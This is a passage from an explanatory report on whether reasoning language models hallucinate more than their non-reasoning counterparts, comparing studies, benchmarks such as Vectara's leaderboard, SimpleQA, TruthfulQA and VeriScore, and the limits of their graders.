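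Tamber and colleagues tested judges on a larger and harder set, FaithBench. It has 75 articles from Vectara's leaderboard, each summarized by ten models, and people labeled the summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of hallucinated summaries that a judge catches and the percentage of faithful ones that it passes. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Judge, reading whole summaries | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
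|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6% |
| Best earlier method (o3-mini with Google's prompt) | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge | 84.0% |

HHEM's score is barely better than guessing, but the test was unusually hard for it. FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. On three other datasets, HHEM scored between 64% and 77%. Its FaithBench score also rose to 66.7% when another model first split each summary into separate claims. The table shows the free version of HHEM. Vectara's documents are inconsistent about whether the first leaderboard used that version or the commercial one.

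Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge as a replacement. It uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge each summary, with a prompt that includes other models' summaries of the same article and their human labels. The labels show the judge where models tend to go wrong on that article, which helps a lot but limits the method to articles that people have already annotated.

Tamber and colleagues calculated the 84% only on summaries that people had labeled either clearly faithful or clearly wrong, which leaves out the benign cases, the ones that matter most for R1. They also ran FaithJudge on 84 summaries labeled benign, and it passed 50 and flagged 34. When given a separate "benign" option, it used that option for only 10 of them. Human annotators often disagree about benign cases too.

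These errors distort model rankings as well as hallucination rates. Ten models form 45 pairs, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard put 16 of them in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. So a small gap between two models on the HHEM leaderboard is weak evidence of which is more faithful.

### Other reasoning models on the first leaderboard

The first four rows below come from Vectara's follow-up on R1, which listed four reasoning models beside their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning model had the higher hallucination rate in each pair. The other four rows are close matches from the August 2025 leaderboard, and the last two compare one model with itself at different thinking settings.

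| Less or no reasoning | Rate | Reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | o1-mini | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 8.0% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% |
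| GPT-5, minimal effort | 4.9% | GPT-5, high effort | 1.4% |

Only two of the eight pairs show a large increase, and both involve early open models from China. QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote summaries averaging 202 words, three times as long as its counterpart's. Longer summaries give a model more chances to add something unsupported, so length may account for part of its increase. Length can't account for R1's increase, because its summaries were shorter than V3's (77 words against 88). Five of the other six pairs differ by less than a point, too little to mean much with this judge. In the sixth, GPT-5 did clearly better with more thinking.

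Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* reported in February 2025 that closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google hallucinated least on Vectara's test. The August list supports this for several of them, including o3-mini at high effort, with a rate of 0.8%, and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1.1%. But o3, the model with the disputed PersonQA result, had a rate of 6.8%, well above GPT-4o's. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 4.8%, compared with 2.1% for Grok 3. Rates varied much more among reasoning models, even those from one company, than they usually did between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart.

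DeepSeek said that R1-0528, an update it released in May 2025, had reduced hallucinations by 45–50% in tasks such as rewriting and summarizing. GDN Online and Verdict's *DeepSeek R1-0528 update enhances AI reasoning capabilities* report the claim, which the company posted on the Chinese platform WeChat. Vectara's figures support it, with R1's hallucination rate falling 46%, from 14.3% to 7.7%, even though its summaries had grown to 139 words on average.

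The March 2025 update to V3, V3-0324, hallucinated in 8.0% of summaries, about twice the original's rate. Within months of Vectara's first report, the gap between DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had closed, mostly because R1 improved but partly because V3 got worse.

Reasoning models do better on FaithJudge, whose leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. Among the models shown on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the three with the lowest hallucination rates all had reasoning training: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and R1-0528 (9.8%). GPT-4o's rate was 15.9%. The poster's selection doesn't include V3, so it can't settle the original comparison.

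The University of Hong Kong (HKU) scored faithfulness and factual accuracy separately, and its results hint at a trade-off. With thinking on, Claude 4 Opus's factual accuracy score rose from 64 to 73, while its faithfulness score fell from 96 to 92. For ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, factual accuracy rose from 57 to 60 and faithfulness fell from 88 to 84. But the faithfulness scores in the ranking are all multiples of four, so the test may have been small, with each item worth 4 points. If so, each model's fall in faithfulness could come from a single answer.

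### Questions the text does not answer

Lech Mazur, who publishes a series of language-model tests on GitHub, measured faithfulness in a different way and found R1 better than V3. His confabulation test gives a model a recent article and a misleading question that the article doesn't answer, and the correct response is that the article has no answer. Mazur personally checked that each of the 201 questions has no answer in its text. A model could do well by always claiming that the answer is missing, so he also asks 2,612 questions that the articles do answer and records how often the model fails to respond.

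The figures below come from versions of his results published in February and August 2025. "Invented" is the percentage of unanswerable questions for which the model made up an answer, and "missed" is the percentage of answerable questions it did not answer.

| Non-reasoning | Invented | Missed | Reasoning | Invented | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 14.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
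| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 29.4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 8.4 | o1 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.2 | 14.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.1 | 13.2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.9 | 16.2 |

The reasoning model invented fewer answers in all five pairs. In the last three, it also missed more answers that were in the text, so some of the improvement came from greater caution. R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved on both measures, which caution can't explain. R1's lead over V3 is only about 14 questions, and chance could account for much of it, but the other four leads are larger.

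OpenAI's later reasoning models don't follow this pattern. At high effort, o3 invented answers to 24.8% of the questions and o4-mini to 26.7%, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o. They failed to answer only 4.0% and 4.8% of answerable questions, respectively. They also almost never declined to answer on SimpleQA.

Mazur kept only questions for which at least one model had made something up, so the percentages are much higher than they would be in ordinary use. He also criticizes an unnamed "popular hallucination leaderboard on GitHub" that uses a model to grade summaries, a description that fits Vectara's. He found that this approach led to many errors and different rankings.

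The two tests probably disagree about R1 mainly because they allow different mistakes, rather than because of judging errors. A model summarizing a few sentences about a familiar film or disease can draw on many true facts that the text leaves out, and R1 tended to include them. Mazur's test uses articles too recent to be in the models' training data, so the models have little relevant information to add. To do well on that test, a model has to check whether the text contains a particular answer, and working through the text step by step may help with that.

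R1 could therefore be better than V3 at detecting when a document doesn't answer a question, but more likely to add facts from its training to a summary. Its higher SimpleQA accuracy fits this explanation, because a model that can recall more facts has more to add.

### The rebuilt leaderboard

By late 2025 the first leaderboard could no longer separate the best models. Many had hallucination rates of 1% or 2%, and a difference of a few summaries could change their order. In November Vectara replaced it with a harder test of more than 7,700 articles, in fields including law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara rates about half of them as high complexity, such as a passage from a processor's technical manual. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives the articles' length as 50 to 24,000 words. Vectara keeps the articles private to stop developers tuning their models to them.

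The prompt is also stricter. The model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge, and its summary can be at most 20% of the original's length. If it can't summarize a text, it may decline with a set sentence.

Reasoning models did badly on the new test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then new, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b all had rates above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates.

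Hallucination rates for the newest models were still high in 2026. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a secondary source, lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of March. Both rates are somewhat lower than Gemini 3 Pro's but about three times Flash-Lite's.

These results are the best current evidence that reasoning models summarize less faithfully, but they are weaker than the R1 and V3 comparison in one way. In its announcement, Vectara compares large reasoning models with a mixed group of other models, not with their own non-reasoning counterparts. Some models in the low-scoring group, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, can also reason, and Vectara doesn't say there whether they did.

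Vectara doesn't say why the reasoning models scored so high, or how many of their hallucinations were benign. One possible cause is overhelping. Another is that a model trained to draw conclusions keeps drawing them when the prompt forbids it. Length could also matter, because a summary 20% as long as a 20,000-word document has 4,000 words, and one unsupported statement in it could count the same as one in a single-sentence summary. These are guesses, and comparing the same model with thinking on and off would help test them.

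Scores from the old and new leaderboards aren't directly comparable, because Vectara changed the documents and the prompt at the same time. The classifier also seems to have changed, from HHEM-2.1 to HHEM-2.3. Each model's new rate covers all the documents it summarized, while the old rate covered only documents that every model had summarized.

Scores from models that took both tests show how much this matters. gpt-oss-120b's hallucination rate rose from 2.4% on the old test to more than 10% on the November test, while Flash-Lite's rose only from 2.9% to 3.3%. GPT-5 scored 1.4% on the old test in August 2025 but above 10% on the November test, so comparing its August score with Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% from November would make it look as if hallucination had increased almost tenfold in three months.

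## Open reasoning models and the models they were built from, on short factual questions

Yao and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a close relative, usually the model its developers had started from, whereas Vectara used a mixed comparison group. They asked both models in each pair the same factual questions without letting them look up answers. Their results, from May 2025, cover twelve pairs of open models, which anyone can download and run. The four reasoning models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning all answered more questions correctly than their counterparts. Most of the other eight, which had only one of these kinds of training, did worse than theirs.

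That same month, *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reported that the reasoning model hallucinated more in six pairs tested on other questions. Both studies tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Yao and colleagues found R1 more accurate than V3, while Li and Ng found it less truthful.

### Twelve pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned on, graded the answers to both quizzes using SimpleQA's grading instructions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

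| Training | Counterpart → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
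| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
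| Distillation only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation only | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

R1's gain on SimpleQA and all four gains on TriviaQA by models with both stages are much larger than chance would produce. The other three gains on SimpleQA are one percentage point or less. GLM-4-Z1-32B, for example, got about 26 more of the 4,326 questions right.

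The gain for Qwen3-32B is a net figure. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared several Qwen3 models' answers to each TriviaQA question with and without thinking. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

Two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning alone did much worse than their base models on TriviaQA. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero missed two thirds of the questions its base model had answered correctly, and DeepMath-Zero missed more than a third.

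The evidence on distillation is more mixed. Yao and colleagues conclude that distilled models hallucinate more, based on a drop in average accuracy across SimpleQA and TriviaQA in all five pairs of models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 35.2% to 25.6%, a large loss however the tests are weighted. But a simple average gives SimpleQA as much weight as TriviaQA, which has four times as many questions. If every question counts equally, Qwen3-14B answers about 190 more of the 22,270 questions correctly than its base model, and the 70B Llama model roughly ties with its counterpart.

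### Does the training recipe explain the pattern?

Yao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training recipe, but model size fits the losses about as well. On TriviaQA, the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one stage of training lost between 16 and 30 points. Results for the five larger models ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 1.7. However, GLM-4-Z1-9B, a small model that had both stages, gained 2.4 points, which supports the recipe explanation.

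The groups also differ in what their models were compared with. For models with one kind of training, Yao and colleagues nearly always used the true starting model. The exception may be the 70B Llama pair, where they label the counterpart a base model but DeepSeek started from the version with chat training. Of the four models with both stages, only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model. R1 was compared with V3, and GLM-4-Z1-9B was compared with a chat model because its developers hadn't released the base model.

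The comparison for Qwen3-32B used the same model with thinking turned off, so it can't show the effect of training. The finding that the full training recipe improves on the starting model therefore depends on a single pair of models, with gains of 0.6 and 2.7 points.

DeepSeek's own tests help here, because the company measured accuracy after each step of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these figures for SimpleQA and for Chinese SimpleQA, a test of the same kind in Chinese:

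| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | 20.1 | not given |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| R1 after step 1 (cold start) | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| R1 after step 2 (reinforcement learning) | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| R1 after step 3 (V3-Base again, imitating 800,000 examples) | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1, finished (second round of reinforcement learning) | 30.1 | 63.7 |
| V3 | 24.9 | 68.0 |

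Reinforcement learning raised SimpleQA accuracy every time, by 5 to 10 points. R1-Zero had no imitation stage, yet it scored as well as the finished R1. R1-Zero is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning alone makes a model worse at recalling facts. Yao and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which is more than 20 times the size of the largest model in their reinforcement-learning group. Part of R1-Zero's gain over V3-Base may come from learning to answer questions, which base models are not trained to do. But R1-Zero also beat V3, which had that training, by more than 5 points.

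Imitation had mixed effects on accuracy. The cold start lowered it by about 2 points, and the 800,000 examples raised it by about 5. The distilled models imitated the same examples, but three of the four that Yao and colleagues tested lost accuracy on SimpleQA. One possible reason for the difference is that the examples came from a model built on V3-Base and so drew on facts that V3-Base had already learned. A small model that imitates them may learn to write confident answers about things it doesn't know. Neither study tested this explanation.

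### Worked examples and failed outputs

Some of the losses may come from the way the models were prompted. A base model tends to continue a text instead of answering it, so Yao and colleagues put three worked examples in front of each question. They gave the same examples to models that use a chat format to keep the comparison fair. However, DeepSeek found that worked examples consistently make R1 perform worse and advises users to leave them out. If the distilled models share this weakness, the examples hurt them while helping the base models they were built from.

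Other losses come from outputs that broke down. Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B look for two faults in the wrong answers. One is repetition, where the model goes round the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. Asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero kept rewriting one misquoted line and never gave an answer. The other fault is a mismatch, where the final answer differs from the one the model reached in its chain of thought. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered Fred Hager. (The study gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

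Of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% showed repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. Even if DeepMath-Zero would otherwise have answered every affected question correctly, the two faults would account for only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

Training also seems unlikely to have erased the missing facts. On average, DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved less than a hundredth as far from their starting values as GLM-4-Z1-32B's did, and GLM-4-Z1-32B became more accurate. It is more likely that training changed how DeepMath-Zero answers. If so, its results are weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects models that can still finish their answers.

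### Right answers, wrong answers and refusals

The biggest limitation of the twelve comparisons is that they report only accuracy, although the judge was also instructed to separate wrong answers from abstentions. R1's accuracy on SimpleQA was 4.7 points higher than V3's, but if its abstention rate was 6 points lower, its wrong-answer rate was 1.3 points higher. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, an abstention rate one point lower would be enough to make its wrong-answer rate higher than that of the model it was built from.

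The twelve pairs are therefore good evidence about which models recall more facts, but weak evidence about which state more falsehoods.

A fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean more hallucination either, because a model also loses accuracy when it refuses to answer. On Chinese SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 68.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the fall mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training. The scores for each training step partly support this. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 63.7% in the last round, which included rewards for harmless answers. But R1 was already about a point behind V3 before that round, so refusals added in it can account for at most about 3 of the 4.3 points. If R1 also refused questions that V3 answered wrongly, it could have made fewer false statements than V3 despite its lower score.

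Yao and colleagues did test something closer to whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. Like Wei and colleagues with SimpleQA, they measured a model's confidence by how often it gave its most common answer, here over ten attempts at each TriviaQA question. The expected calibration error is the gap between that confidence and the actual chance of being right, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

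| Reasoning model | Training | Counterpart's error | Its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation only | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation only | 0.110 | 0.183 |

Confidence became a better guide to correctness in the GLM model and a worse one in the other three. That matches the accuracy results, but one model for each of two recipes is too few to establish a rule.

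Yao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They report that it did worse on models with only one kind of training. But nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracy figures are identical to the models' own TriviaQA scores. This looks like a copying mistake, so the classifier results are best ignored.

### TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA

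Li and Ng used three tests that ask for something other than an obscure fact:

- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. A version of GPT-3 with extra training judges whether each answer is truthful. Under the test's rules, declining to answer counts as truthful.
- **HalluQA** has 450 questions in Chinese. GPT-4 judges the answers in much the same way.
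- **HaluEval**, in the version they used, has 10,000 questions, each with two candidate answers. The model must pick the correct one.

They compared V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and four of DeepSeek's small distilled models with chat models of the same size. They report that the reasoning models had dramatically higher hallucination rates on all three tests. Their table of scores includes both models for three of these six pairs, as well as GPT-4o and o1, which were not among the six. The hallucination rates below, in percent, are 100 minus those scores.

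| Counterpart → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 47.0 → 54.8 | 29.4 → 48.2 | 40.9 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 → 93.1 | 61.6 → 88.4 | 68.0 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.6 → 91.2 | 63.3 → 85.4 | 87.8 → 95.4 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 41.0 → 37.6 | 37.4 → 29.8 | 46.9 → 44.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on every test, by margins that chance would rarely produce. o1 did better than GPT-4o on every test, although only the HaluEval gap is clearly more than chance. Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, but the results for o1 and GPT-4o don't fit that conclusion.

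The HaluEval results for the small models are hard to believe as they stand. A model that picked at random between two answers would be wrong 50% of the time, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong 88% of the time. Many of its outputs probably contained no usable choice and counted as errors, since it is unlikely that the model could recognize the right answer and nearly always chose the other one. Models had to put their reasoning and answer between particular tags, which a small model could easily get wrong. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B guessed at random whenever it did choose, it made no usable choice on about three quarters of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, also did worse than chance.

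Two other choices could have exaggerated the increases. Li and Ng set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.0 for every model. DeepSeek used 0.6 in its own tests of R1, and so did Yao and colleagues. Randomness may do more harm to a long chain of thought, where one bad step can affect everything after it. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was also poorly matched with its counterpart, because it began as a mathematics specialist and may have known less about other subjects from the start.

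To find out why R1 did worse, Li and Ng randomly chose 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had got right and R1 had got wrong, and read R1's outputs by hand. They sorted the errors into four groups by cause. Most came from a mistake in the reasoning. In the next most common group, R1 reasoned correctly but then gave an answer that didn't match its reasoning. In the other two groups, R1 either reached the right answer but kept reasoning and abandoned it, or gave output that was incomplete or didn't match the expected answer.

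The finding that most errors came from faulty reasoning is not very informative, because when a model's answer follows from its reasoning, a wrong answer nearly always means the reasoning went wrong somewhere. The sample also leaves out every question that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so it can't show how often reasoning helped.

### Why the two studies disagree about R1

Both studies found that the small distilled models R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did worse than their counterparts. The studies disagree about R1, probably because their tests differ in what they require and in how they treat a model that declines to answer.

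SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall, which a chain of thought can improve even when there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied questions from the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, 90% of which need only one fact. Reasoning helped models no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones, so the benefit probably doesn't come mainly from breaking questions into parts.

Recalling more facts helps less on TruthfulQA, because the hard part is rejecting a familiar falsehood. R1 also tends to add unrequested background, as Vectara found in the model's summaries, and a longer answer contains more statements that the judge could mark wrong.

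The two benchmarks also score declined questions differently. Declining to answer earns nothing when SimpleQA is scored by accuracy, but it counts as truthful on TruthfulQA. If R1 declines less often than V3, that could both raise its SimpleQA score and lower its TruthfulQA score. Neither study published the abstention rates needed to test this.

None of this explains the gap on HaluEval, where a model only has to choose between two answers. R1 was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, while V3 was right 70.6% of the time. Yet R1 beats V3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 90.8% to 88.5%, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. So R1 has no general difficulty choosing between answers. Something particular to HaluEval, or to the way Li and Ng ran it, seems to have caused much of the gap. Their TruthfulQA and HalluQA results, where the gaps are about 8 points,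 are better evidence against R1.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Yao co-wrote, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. It says the question is still under debate for models with both training stages, and cites these two studies for the opposing views.

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the twelve-pair comparison with newer open models. The closest is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested 23 models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any answer that treats such a term as real is a hallucination, so the test measures abstention, which accuracy figures leave out. Reasoning models often abstained less than smaller general-purpose models did. One of the reasoning models was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is also in the twelve pairs.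 *PhantomBench* did not test its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, so the results can't show whether distillation made it more likely to invent an answer.

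## Long answers checked claim by claim

R1 answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than V3, but each of those questions asks for a single fact. People also ask models for biographies, explanations and advice, and a long answer can contain dozens of facts that the question didn't specify. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper first posted in August 2025, found that on such answers R1's hallucination rate was on average 10 percentage points higher than V3's across six sets of questions. The rate for the reasoning model QwQ-32B was 13 points higher than for Qwen2.5-32B.

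### How a long answer gets a score

The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked models for biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score is a simple fraction:

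factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

ChatGPT scored 58%, which leaves a hallucination rate of 42%. This rate is the long-answer version of the error rate among attempts. Neither rate counts what a model leaves out, so a model can improve its score by saying less.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to other kinds of writing. Their grader, VeriScore, works in three steps:

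1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that someone could check. It skips advice, opinions and figures of speech, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape.
2. A program enters each claim into Google and collects the titles and short text excerpts of up to ten results.
3. A second model decides whether those results support the claim.

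A longer answer can contain more true facts and still get a worse rate. Take two invented answers to the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| Supported | 9 | 30 |
| Unsupported | 1 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 25% |

The long answer has more than three times as many supported claims, and some readers would prefer it. A model may have a higher hallucination rate because it gives more detail, and checking this requires the number of supported claims as well as the rate.

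### Two pairs of models on six test sets

Chen and colleagues used VeriScore and reported both precision and the average number of supported claims per answer, labeled "supported" below. Their test sets include 250 LongFact questions about particular objects, the 183 names from FActScore, and 532 difficult requests that people had sent to chatbots (FactBench-Hard). The hallucination rates below are 100 minus precision. Each arrow runs from the non-reasoning model to the reasoning model.

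| Test set | V3 → R1, rate (%) | V3 → R1, supported | Qwen2.5 → QwQ, rate (%) | Qwen2.5 → QwQ, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 25.0 → 34.7 | 43.1 → 42.1 | 26.4 → 43.3 | 33.8 → 42.8 |
| FAVA | 37.0 → 49.2 | 36.6 → 32.2 | 42.2 → 55.7 | 25.2 → 34.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 33.1 → 44.5 | 35.2 → 30.0 | 34.3 → 46.9 | 27.4 → 36.3 |
| Biography | 60.2 → 68.2 | 24.0 → 19.0 | 73.5 → 84.5 | 10.1 → 10.7 |
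| Factory-Hard | 77.7 → 85.2 | 10.9 → 8.0 | 77.4 → 86.1 | 8.9 → 8.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 37.1 → 49.9 | 34.2 → 30.5 | 37.8 → 53.9 | 26.1 → 31.5 |
| Average | 45.0 → 55.3 | 30.7 → 27.0 | 48.6 → 61.7 | 21.9 → 27.3 |

The reasoning model had the higher rate in all twelve comparisons, by at least 7.5 points, so chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the more helpful answer in each pair. It chose R1's over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's over Qwen2.5's 68% of the time, so a reader who judged by general quality might not notice the difference in accuracy.

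Li and Ng had already tested the same two pairs of models on other questions and reached the same conclusion. This agreement strengthens the finding for these models but doesn't extend it to others. Later papers sometimes treat the result as true of reasoning models in general. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites it to support the statement that reasoning models are often more prone to hallucination than their counterparts, but makes no comparison of its own.

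### Whether length or detail explains the gap

Dividing the average number of supported claims by the average precision gives a rough figure for the total number of claims in an answer.

| Claims per answer | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 31 | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| Unsupported (estimate) | 25 | 33 | 21 | 44 |
| Total (estimate) | 56 | 60 | 43 | 71 |

Extra detail doesn't explain R1's higher rate of unsupported claims. R1 made only slightly more claims than V3, but a smaller share of them was supported on each test set. On the biographies, both models made about 60 claims per answer, yet R1's unsupported rate was 8 percentage points higher.

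QwQ made about 28 more claims per answer than Qwen2.5, but only about 5 of those had support. On the biographies, it made roughly 30 more claims but less than one more supported claim.

It is harder to say how much of QwQ's gap comes from length alone. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They traced most of the fall to the model running out of facts it knew well, and found that early mistakes did little to cause later ones. GPT-4o lost only 4 points over a fivefold increase in length, while QwQ scored 13 points below its counterpart with 1.7 times as many claims. In proportional terms, though, GPT-4o's error rate rose by about 70%, and QwQ's was only 27% above its counterpart's. A 32-billion-parameter model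 also knows less than GPT-4o and would run out of reliable facts sooner. Length could therefore account for a good part of QwQ's gap, though a model that has run out of facts can also stop writing.

### Unsupported claims that may be true

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, they found that the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. If the proportions are similar for R1 and V3, the search results contradict only about one in sixteen of the claims that count as hallucinations.

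Some inconclusive claims are invented, and others are just hard to look up. Song and colleagues could neither confirm nor refute the claim that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned both. FActScore has a similar weakness because it checks a biography against only one Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues cite a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the statement unsupported because the director's name is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. In their tests, FActScore agreed with human checkers on 70% of claims. Their own grader, which tries Wikipedia first and then Google, agreed on 89%.

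The choice of grader can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. On the 183 biographies, Zhao and colleagues' grader rated 5% to 10% of GPT-4o's claims as unsupported, while VeriScore rated 60% of V3's claims as unsupported. These are different models, but VeriScore also gave GPT-4o a low score on biographies, 56.7 out of 100, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. A statement such as "R1 hallucinates in 55% of its claims" therefore means little unless it names the grader.

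The strict grader may have biased the comparison between R1 and V3, because it may not have been equally strict with both. Song and colleagues found that long, complicated claims are especially likely to be judged inconclusive, so a model that writes more intricate or obscure claims would get a worse rate even if they were all true. R1 might be such a model, since many of the facts it added to Vectara's summaries were true. People could settle this by checking a sample of both models' unsupported claims, but Chen and colleagues did no human checking because of the cost, which they estimated at about $4 per answer.

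### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, reduced the problem of missing evidence by making models name their sources. They also wanted harder questions, because the best models had nearly stopped making detectable errors on sets such as LongFact. (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart that covers GPT-5 and older models, includes rates of about 1% there.)

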